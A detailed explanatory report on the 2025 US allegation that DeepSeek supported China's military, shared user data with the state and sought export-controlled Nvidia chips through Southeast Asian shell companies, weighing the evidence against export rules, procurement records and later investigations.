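# The June 2025 US allegation that DeepSeek aided China's military and tried to evade chip export controls

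## DeepSeek and the US chip rules before June 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. On 23 June 2025, Reuters reported that a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, had accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence services, sharing user data with the state, and seeking restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. NDTV reprinted the report under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which is stronger than the official's own words. Much of the argument over the chips depends on purchase dates, because the United States restricted Nvidia's AI chips model by model between 2022 and 2025, and a purchase that was lawful one month could be a violation the next.

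Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's backing. Access to advanced chips constrained the company more than money did. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. The launch caused US technology stocks to lose about $1 trillion in value. Washington had two possible explanations for DeepSeek's success, both uncomfortable. Either Chinese developers could get close to the frontier with the weaker chips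 that US law let them buy, which would mean the export controls were preserving less of a US lead than officials had hoped, or DeepSeek had chips it was not supposed to have.

### The restrictions by date

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced a new control category, 3A090, for high-performance chips (BIS 2022). Exporting such a chip to China, re-exporting it there from a third country, or transferring it within China now required a licence, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. It gave military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as its reasons. The rule defines chips by performance and does not name the H100, then Nvidia's newest AI chip. Nvidia said in a May 2025 quarterly filing that the autumn 2022 restrictions affected the H100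 and its predecessor, the A100.

The 2022 definition covered a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the interconnect, kept most of the processing power, and lawfully sold the result in China as the H800. Fortune (2023) describes the 800-series chips as designed specifically for China, and the 2023 rule as an attempt to close the loophole.

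The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) in October 2023, with an effective date of 17 November. According to the National Law Review, BIS dropped the interconnect test and added a test of performance density, so slowing a chip's interconnect no longer helped it avoid the controls. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the rule covered the H800 and A800. Six days later, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, the government told the company that the restrictions applied immediately, so unlicensed H800 sales to China had to stop in late October instead of mid-November. The rule did not retroactively outlaw lawful sales of H800s that had already been delivered.

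Nvidia then offered China a weaker chip, the H20. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, exceeded the 2023 thresholds from the start, so Nvidia could never sell them to China without a licence.

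A much broader measure, the "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so the rule has little bearing on what was legal in June.

### What was legal in June 2025

Shipping an H100 chip to China without a licence had been illegal since 2022. The licence requirement depended on the chip and the destination, so it applied whether the buyer was a university, a hedge fund or a military laboratory.

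Selling the H100 to a company in Singapore or Malaysia could be lawful, since BIS did not require a licence for either country. If that company then sent the chip on to China without a licence, it broke the 2022 rule, which covered re-exports as well as exports. The October 2023 rule also required a licence when the buyer, wherever it was located, had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. A Chinese firm therefore could not order H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, even if the chips were to stay in Malaysia. A shell company, which has little business of its own, could be used to evade this requirement by hiding the real buyer.

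If a Chinese firm rents computing time on H100s in a Malaysian data centre, no chip enters China and the firm never owns one. This was generally legal in June 2025. The Reuters story that NDTV ran gives two exceptions: the Chinese company is on a US trade blacklist, or the chip exporter knows that the company is using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. A US rule of November 2026 restricted some of this renting.

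The knowledge exception had become somewhat wider a few weeks earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dated 13 May, stated that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses in China as well as weapons of mass destruction. The statement was guidance, not a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) warned that it gave exporters "knowledge" of the risk, which could itself trigger a licence requirement. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, added that knowledge includes wilful blindness. A data-centre supplier could therefore need a licence if it had good reason to think that its Chinese customer worked for military intelligence, but not merely because an ordinary commercial customer was Chinese.

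The blacklist is mainly the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company US goods, software or technology, and BIS usually refuses. The End-User Review Committee, a government panel, handles changes to the list. BIS listed four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear explosive work, and seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or weapons programmes. A company need not have broken US law to be listed. As the law firm Crowell & Moring points out, BIS can list a foreign firm for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests.

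DeepSeek was not on the list in June 2025, so the exception for blacklisted companies did not apply to it. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) acknowledged that nothing in the public record identified DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia's engineers gave it technical help.

### The $5.58 million training run

DeepSeek's own account of its hardware is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company writes that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and it counts the work in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2,664,000 of them. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning 5,000. DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

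2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Spread over 2,048 chips, the pre-training hours come to about 1,300 hours per chip, or 54 days, and DeepSeek says pre-training took less than two months.

But the $5.58 million is only part of what it cost to create V3, and DeepSeek does not claim otherwise. The report expressly excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs in which developers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. The figure also leaves out salaries, and because it is a rental price, it is a poor guide to the cost of buying 2,048 chips and building somewhere to run them. Part of V3's reasoning ability came from distillation, which meant training it on the outputs of a model in the R1 series. The table does not include the cost of developing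 that model, and it gives no figure for R1 itself. News coverage often blurred these distinctions. The June 2025 Reuters story, for example, compared the $5.58 million with the cost of "the models", V3 and R1 together.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of similar or lower performance. Llama needed 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many hours as V3 and on better chips. Matching Meta with a small number of deliberately weakened chips would have been remarkable, so the comparison gave sceptics another reason to suspect that DeepSeek had used more chips than it admitted, or had used H100s.

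Most of that gap has an innocent explanation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token (word fragment), while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. Training work grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Both models trained on around 15 trillion tokens, so Llama should have needed about eleven times as much work. The hours therefore look believable for a single run. But they don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned in total, or what it used for experiments, for R1, or for serving users, so they don't rule out the suspected use of undeclared H100s.

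The House committee's 2026 letter cites internal Nvidia records for the figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, but those records are weak confirmation. The sentence the letter quotes from them matches the abstract of DeepSeek's report word for word, so Nvidia's staff were probably repeating DeepSeek's number rather than measuring it.

Besides restricting individual chips, the 2022 rule required a licence for certain items going into a "supercomputer" in China. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that was arguing for restrictions on the H20, wrote that the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 was "likely in breach" of this restriction, according to a Reuters story republished as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If the think tank was right, H800s that were lawful to sell one by one may not have been lawful to supply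 for DeepSeek's declared cluster.

### What others had already alleged

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, gave the largest number in circulation when he told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. That would be about 24 times the size of the declared V3 cluster, and nobody could lawfully have shipped H100s to China without a licence. Three people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify any number.

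On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan body that investigates strategic competition with Beijing, published a report called "DeepSeek Unmasked", which it summarized in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee alleged that DeepSeek sends American users' data to China and that its infrastructure has links to several Chinese companies, including the state-owned operator China Mobile. Reuters traced the data claim to DeepSeek's own privacy disclosures, which can show where data goes but not that a government agency has read it.

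The committee's April 2025 report was more cautious about chips in its text than in its title. It said DeepSeek was "reportedly" developed on more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by circumventing the controls. The summary does not break that total down by model, so the figure proves little. The H100, H800 and H20 were all subject to export controls by mid-April 2025, but DeepSeek could have bought H800s lawfully until October 2023 and H20s until the week before the report came out. The committee's January 2026 letter dropped the qualifications and stated that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing the April 2025 report.

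The only criminal case that people had linked to DeepSeek by then was in Singapore. American lawmakers were already suspicious of Singapore because it accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter. That figure is based on where customers receive their invoices. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

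Later that month prosecutors there charged Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming with fraud. Wei and Woon were executives of a group of companies called Aperia. According to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the two men and a colleague falsely told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly made a similar false claim to Super Micro on behalf of another firm, Luxuriate Your Life. Investigators found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia.

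These charges are for lying to suppliers under Singaporean law, not for breaking US export rules, and their link to DeepSeek is weak and came from local media. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, writes that the case came to light after a US investigation into DeepSeek's chip purchases, but the home affairs minister said in March 2025 that it began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from a foreign government. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, writes that the servers went to China, while the police account traces them only as far as Malaysia. The charges, as the press has described them, do not mention DeepSeek.

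Prosecutors later charged Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies in July, when police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Wei pleaded not guilty that month. In mid-November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), two companies where Shi held senior posts acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and police say he had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies. The November coverage mentions no convictions.

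## What the official alleged and how the companies answered

The anonymous State Department official gave the interview to Reuters reporter Michael Martina. Reuters presented the accusation as the US government's assessment of DeepSeek, which nobody had reported before. The official pointed to Chinese military procurement records, but Reuters could not independently verify them. The story, as NDTV carried it, quotes no contract, intelligence report or other document.

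The State Department may have repeated the main claims the next day, 24 June. According to Turkistan Press' *It was reported that DeepSeek supports China's military and espionage activities* (2025), a department spokesperson told Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, much the same thing. That would make the accusation a departmental position and not just one person's remarks. But the account is second-hand and reads like a machine translation, so it is weak evidence.

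### Military and intelligence work

The official's broadest claim was that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to the Chinese military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can download V3 or R1 and run it on its own machines, and DeepSeek has no practical way to stop it. But the official alleged that DeepSeek had actively helped the military, saying that its support "goes above and beyond open-source access to DeepSeek's AI models".

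It is much less clear what DeepSeek did. The official's most specific statement was that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but the official did not identify an institution, a date or a contract. "Technology services" could mean anything from helping a laboratory install a public model to building a military system. The story contains no example of support for the intelligence services, unless one counts the separate claim about user data.

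The official also said that procurement records of the PLA and bodies affiliated with China's defence industry refer to DeepSeek more than 150 times. This was the easiest claim to test because outsiders could search for the same records. But the figure counts references, not contracts with DeepSeek, and a military buyer can request a machine that runs DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek being involved in the sale. The figure also combines the armed forces with the companies and institutes that supply them, and the official did not give separate counts.

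According to Turkistan Press, the spokesperson also told Voice of America that Chinese media had praised DeepSeek's contributions to military units, that DeepSeek had collaborated on AI research with institutes tied to the army and defence departments, and that some of its researchers had affiliations with institutions on a US sanctions list. The joint research would come closest to showing active support. The affiliations are weaker evidence, because a researcher can have a post at a sanctioned university without DeepSeek doing any work for the army. The press praise could easily refer to units running downloaded copies of its models.

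### User data

The official said DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The House committee had already alleged that Americans' data goes to China, and Chinese law requires companies to give the government data when it asks. Those points suggest that the state could obtain the data, but the official claimed it was already receiving it.

The official did not say which agency received the data, how much it received, or whether DeepSeek volunteered the data or was responding to legal demands. "User information and statistics" could mean people's conversations with the chatbot, account details, or little more than usage totals. These possibilities differ greatly in seriousness for a service that, according to Reuters, has tens of millions of daily users.

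### Chips

The official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100s, without giving a number. The official also said that "DeepSeek sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls", and that it was seeking access to data centres in the region so that it could use American chips remotely. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, or to give further details about the shell companies, so the story does not identify who owned them, which countries they were in or what they tried to buy.

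The word "evaded" in the headline came from Reuters, not NDTV, since the same headline appears over Martina's byline in a Hoover Institution news digest, *China on Cusp of Seeing Over 100 DeepSeeks, Ex-Top Official Says* (2025). An AI-generated summary box on NDTV's page went further and stated that DeepSeek "uses" shell companies to get restricted chips. Asia Times kept "sought to use" in its own article on the interview.

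Everything the official said about chips could be true even if every attempt to use a shell company had failed. Reuters paraphrased the official as saying that DeepSeek was employing workarounds to gain access to advanced chips. That gives the headline some support, and if DeepSeek had large volumes of a chip that nobody could ship to China without a licence, it might seem that some evasion must have worked. But a company that rents time on H100s in Malaysia also has access to them, and in June 2025 renting them would generally have broken no US rule.

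Reuters' own reporting gave better support for "evaded". Three sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban. Their claim does not depend on the official, but they are also anonymous, and the story does not explain how they knew or how DeepSeek got the chips.

Alexandr Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s, which Reuters' sources thought far too high, may have come from confusing the H100 with Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and H20. On 31 January 2025, in an estimate quoted by Asia Times, the research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and explicitly said this did not mean 50,000 H100s. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order. Ten thousand H100s would be consistent with what Reuters' sources said, and would still be nearly five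 times the number of chips in the cluster that DeepSeek declared for V3. But this was an outside estimate, and it too concerned access, so it does not establish where the chips were or who owned them.

### Which of the alleged conduct was illegal

Even if all of the official's claims were true, they would mean quite different things under the export rules in force in June 2025.

| Alleged conduct | Position under US export rules in June 2025 |
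|---|---|
| Supporting the PLA or the intelligence services | Not in itself a breach, but a possible reason to put DeepSeek on the Entity List |
| Giving user data to the Chinese state | Not an export-control matter |
| Having H100s in China, obtained after the ban | Someone broke the 2022 rule, unless BIS had licensed the shipment |
| Buying H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia | Illegal without a licence if the chips went on to China; from late 2023, illegal even if they stayed abroad |
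| Renting time on H100s in a Southeast Asian data centre | Generally lawful |

The official said DeepSeek "sought" to use shell companies. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, prohibit attempted violations as well as completed ones. If DeepSeek tried to buy H100s through a shell company to avoid the licence requirement, it could have broken US law without receiving any chips.

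Remote access is a separate issue from the shell companies, although the official mentioned both in the same sentence, which makes them sound like parts of one illegal scheme. Since DeepSeek was not blacklisted, a breach would have depended on what the chip supplier knew. The military allegation could have made a difference here, but the official did not accuse any supplier or data centre of knowing that DeepSeek worked for military intelligence. An anonymous official's general remarks are weak evidence that a particular company knew what a particular customer was doing, although one could argue that suppliers were on notice once Reuters published its story.

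When Reuters asked whether new penalties would follow, the official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time". A year later, the government had still not blacklisted DeepSeek, although an interagency panel had approved doing so, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

### The replies from DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, its acquisition of Nvidia chips or the alleged shell companies. Its main public account of its hardware therefore remained its technical report on V3, which covers only that model's training.

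An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." This may contradict the three sources, depending on what "used" refers to. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s, as it says it did, and also had some H100s for experiments or for serving users. Nvidia did not say which models or period its review covered, and Reuters did not report how the company conducted it.

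Nvidia was in a good position to know some of this because its staff had worked with DeepSeek in 2024. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported on a congressional letter that describes extensive technical assistance, based on Nvidia's own documents. Engineers who help a customer get more out of its chips normally know which chips they are, but they may not know about others the customer bought through intermediaries. Nvidia also had an interest in the answer, because evidence that its chips were reaching China illegally would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

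In a separate prepared statement, Nvidia said that it does not support parties that have violated US export controls or are on the US entity lists. DeepSeek was not on those lists, and whether it had violated the controls was in dispute, so the statement did not resolve the allegations against it. Nvidia also said that the controls had left it "effectively out of the China data center market", which now belonged to competitors such as Huawei. Nvidia would have had reason to make this argument about US policy whatever DeepSeek had done.

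US officials had not alleged that Nvidia knew of any work by DeepSeek for the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who wrote the 2026 letter, did not allege this either. He wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support", according to the Reuters text on LexisNexis.

### The Chinese government's reply

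China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters before publication. On 6 February, after several countries restricted DeepSeek's products, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had defended the company by objecting to the politicisation of technology, according to CGTN's *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025). The ministry's published transcripts of Guo's first two briefings after the Reuters story, on 24 and 25 June, contain no questions about DeepSeek. Reporters at the first briefing asked about Iran, fentanyl and a development bank, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2025* (2025).

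China's Defence Ministry replied on 26 June. Asked about the Reuters story at a regular news conference, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang said, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." Jiang (2025) called this a "brief rebuttal" in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, an article in the state-run China Daily. Zhang rejected the story as a whole. He is not quoted as addressing the procurement records, the services to PLA institutes, the user data or the chips, so his reply does not help determine which of the official's claims are true.

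### Malaysia's inquiry

By the time Reuters published, Malaysia was already looking into a case that resembled the official's claim about remote access. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. The trade ministry said on 18 June that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The ministry did not name the Chinese company, and the coverage does not identify it as DeepSeek.

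Malaysia's trade ministry had little basis in domestic law to act. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, and data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law, the ministry said in a statement reproduced in Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*. It described Malaysia as neutral on other countries' unilateral sanctions, but it had advised companies to follow foreign export controls that applied to their international business, to avoid being sanctioned themselves. Beijing responded to the same reports by saying that it requires Chinese firms to obey local law and opposes pressure on other countries to limit their cooperation with China.

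In mid-July, the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Malaysia had so far found no evidence of large-scale smuggling of AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). The Sun's *MITI finds no proof of AI chips smuggling in Malaysia* reports that the investigation was continuing. The ministry does not appear to have published a separate finding on the company with the hard drives.

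The minister's statement also did not rule out wrongdoing. In March, Tengku Zafrul had said that local investigators found no evidence that the servers in the Singapore fraud case reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. If the servers entered Malaysia, as Singapore's government said they did, they were either elsewhere in the country or had left it.

On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or move through the country any high-performance US AI chip, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such a chip will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The measure let Malaysia act against a shell company sending H100s on to China, but it did not cover a Chinese company that rents the chips in Malaysia and takes only the trained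 model back to China.

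## What later evidence showed about the military, user data and chips

DeepSeek's technology can reach the Chinese military in three ways. A PLA unit can download and run the open weights, a contractor can build a product on them and sell it to the PLA, or DeepSeek can provide a service directly to the PLA. Only direct supply matches the official's central claim that DeepSeek's support went beyond open-source access. DeepSeek might not know about the downloads or the contractors' sales. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models and that contractors build on them, but very little about whether DeepSeek supplies the PLA directly.

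### Procurement records and military contractors

*Artificial Eyes*, a report by Haver (2025) for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, was published six days before the Reuters story. It counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement documents of the PLA and China's defence industry as of late May 2025. The official gave the same figure and also grouped the armed forces with the defence industry, so the official may well have been using Haver's count. If so, the study doesn't independently confirm the official's figure. Haver also noted that some of the references are to the same documents, so there were fewer than 150 documents.

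The earliest document was from February 2025, the month after R1 came out, and most were from March, April and May. Haver found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to rival Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. She concluded that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly, but that the procurement records did not show whether it was using them for intelligence.

Her evidence on intelligence came from a contractor, TRS Information Technology. TRS wrote in its 2024 annual report that it had built its own model, Tuotian, on a DeepSeek model and had derived nine specialised models from Tuotian. One of them handles open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and social media. TRS listed "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities among that model's customers. In March 2025 it announced that it had also integrated R1, and it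 advertised a simulation tool for predicting how international crises escalate.

This is the most specific public evidence that DeepSeek's technology has reached Chinese military intelligence work, but it comes from a vendor describing its own sales. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Even if TRS's account is accurate, TRS was the supplier, and DeepSeek may have done no more than publish a model.

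American companies have been in a similar position. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions used Meta's Llama to build a model for open-source intelligence and wrote about it in June 2024. Few people would say that Meta "willingly provided" support to the PLA for that reason. The same kind of evidence should count against DeepSeek only if there is something more, such as a contract, technical help or at least knowledge of who the customer was.

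The next large search of the records came in October 2025 with *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Its analysts went through six months of notices on a PLA procurement platform and found dozens that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The analysts acknowledge that these are a tiny share of what the PLA buys, since the platform posts around 25,000 notices a day.

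Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm cleared for classified projects. 100 Trust sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, and a significant share of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi. A PLA unit that buys this equipment to run DeepSeek's models deals with 100 Trust and has no obvious need to deal with DeepSeek itself.

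The Jamestown Foundation also found disagreement inside the PLA about how useful the models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued that DeepSeek's efficiency suits it to drones and other platforms with little power or bandwidth. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms, and that the "more compact" V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced risky tactical outputs, such as over-aggressive target assignments. Other evaluators complained that response times fluctuated and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

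Some PLA literature on DeepSeek may reflect little hands-on experience. The full versions of V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, so the academy's experts were wrong to call V3 the smaller model, unless they were comparing different versions. Such articles show that PLA researchers are interested in DeepSeek, but they are poor evidence that any unit has fielded it.

Reuters did its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that month. The review appeared in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that referred to Qwen. It also described a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025, and a patent filing in which Beihang University used DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions. Reuters could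 not establish whether all the products had been built.

In the same story, carried by NDTV, a State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation of military and intelligence support to Reuters, in almost the same words the anonymous official had used in June. The claim was thus the department's position by October 2025. But the published remarks again included no contract, institution or date, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

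Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied the largest collection of documents, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), they found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. Some of the requests were for DeepSeek's models, even though V3 came out only at the end of that period. Many were for small amounts of money with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The researchers make clear that a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system or that the PLA adopted it.

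Many of the requests in the CSET study required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek supplied the PLA directly in those cases. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and could not have met that condition before 2026, but an established contractor could have bid and offered DeepSeek's model as part of its product. Probasco and colleagues take the requests for DeepSeek's models as a sign that the rule did not apply to every request. That follows only if the PLA expected DeepSeek itself to bid.

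*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gave examples from a newer set of documents. That November, two House committees published more in a joint report, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training range in Anhui Province that could integrate DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
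| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s for a laboratory's modelling research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek-based system for translation, drafting documents, flight-path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system, able to support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families, all working on an internal network without internet access | IANS |
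| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help write medical records and assist clinical decisions | IANS |

The House committees also cited a 10 July notice for a cyber range, with wording so close to the Anhui notice that both may be for the same project. They did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

In several of these notices, the PLA wanted to run the model on its own equipment. On a network with no internet connection, DeepSeek could not operate the model remotely or see what soldiers typed into it. DeepSeek could still have helped install or tune the model, but so could any competent contractor. The PLA was also often willing to use Qwen instead, which suggests it was choosing among available models rather than relying on a special relationship with one developer.

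DeepSeek is not the supplier in any of the contracts these researchers describe. This matters because procurement records are the evidence the official pointed to. But it does not prove that DeepSeek never worked for the PLA, since the researchers could see only unclassified documents and informal help might leave no public record. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China has a classified annex, and the State Department may also have had intelligence it could not publish.

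The joint report alleges direct contact between the military and another company, the Beijing AI developer Zhipu. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, though they did not say what was discussed. A similar finding about DeepSeek would support the official's claim much better than many more procurement notices would.

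Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, treated the procurement evidence as stronger than this in his January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. He wrote that DeepSeek had appeared to be a civilian research lab when Nvidia worked with it, and that its "true nature" became clear only later. As evidence, the letter cites the Jamestown research and reports that military hospitals and defence mobilisation units had deployed DeepSeek's models. This is good reason to think that the PLA uses the models, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was secretly a military contractor.

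### User data

The official alleged that DeepSeek had given user data to the Chinese state. A legal duty to hand over data, or a technical route by which data reaches China, would not by itself show that this happened. The legal duty applies to every Chinese company, so it is a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's app but not evidence of anything DeepSeek has done.

South Korea's data-protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, produced the best evidence of a technical route for user data to reach China. It announced its findings on 24 April 2025, two months before the Reuters story. DeepSeek had transferred South Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek had not obtained users' consent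 or disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy.

DeepSeek sent what people typed into the chatbot, along with device, network and app information, to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected around 1.5 million users. That figure may be too high. The service had about 50,000 daily users, and multiplying that by 30 days gives 1.5 million. If the regulator calculated it that way, it counted people who used the app daily 30 times each.

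DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services and told the regulator it had sent the information to improve the user experience, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. It also said it had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April. A commission official said DeepSeek had acknowledged giving too little consideration to South Korean data law and had voluntarily suspended new downloads, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. Asked about the findings, Beijing said it was not familiar with the "specific situation".

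The regulator issued a corrective recommendation that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and delete the prompts it had already transferred, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator had also criticised a lack of safeguards for children under 14, after which DeepSeek added age checks.

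These findings are better evidence than the official's statement because a regulator investigated, named a recipient and obtained a partial admission. They also show that DeepSeek's privacy policy did not reliably describe where data went. But the recipients were companies. For the official's claim to be true, Volcano Engine, DeepSeek or someone else holding the data would have had to give it to a state agency. Neither the reported South Korean findings nor Moolenaar's letter documents such a transfer. The letter repeats the committee's claim that Americans' data travels through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company, but that claim is also about the data's route.

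Chinese police use DeepSeek's models, but this is separate from the claim about user data. Jamestown Foundation found that police were embedding the models in video-surveillance systems and testing them for combining case files, though most of these projects were pilots and police mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. In these systems, police put their own data into the model and don't need conversations from users of DeepSeek's app.

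### Chips

The later allegations about DeepSeek's chips mostly concern Blackwells, while the official's claim in June 2025 was about H100s. The later allegations therefore can't confirm that claim, though they would make it more believable if true.

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia replied that such smuggling seemed "far-fetched". The law was simpler for Blackwells than for the H800, because any unlicensed Blackwell in China meant that someone had broken the export rules, no matter when it was bought.

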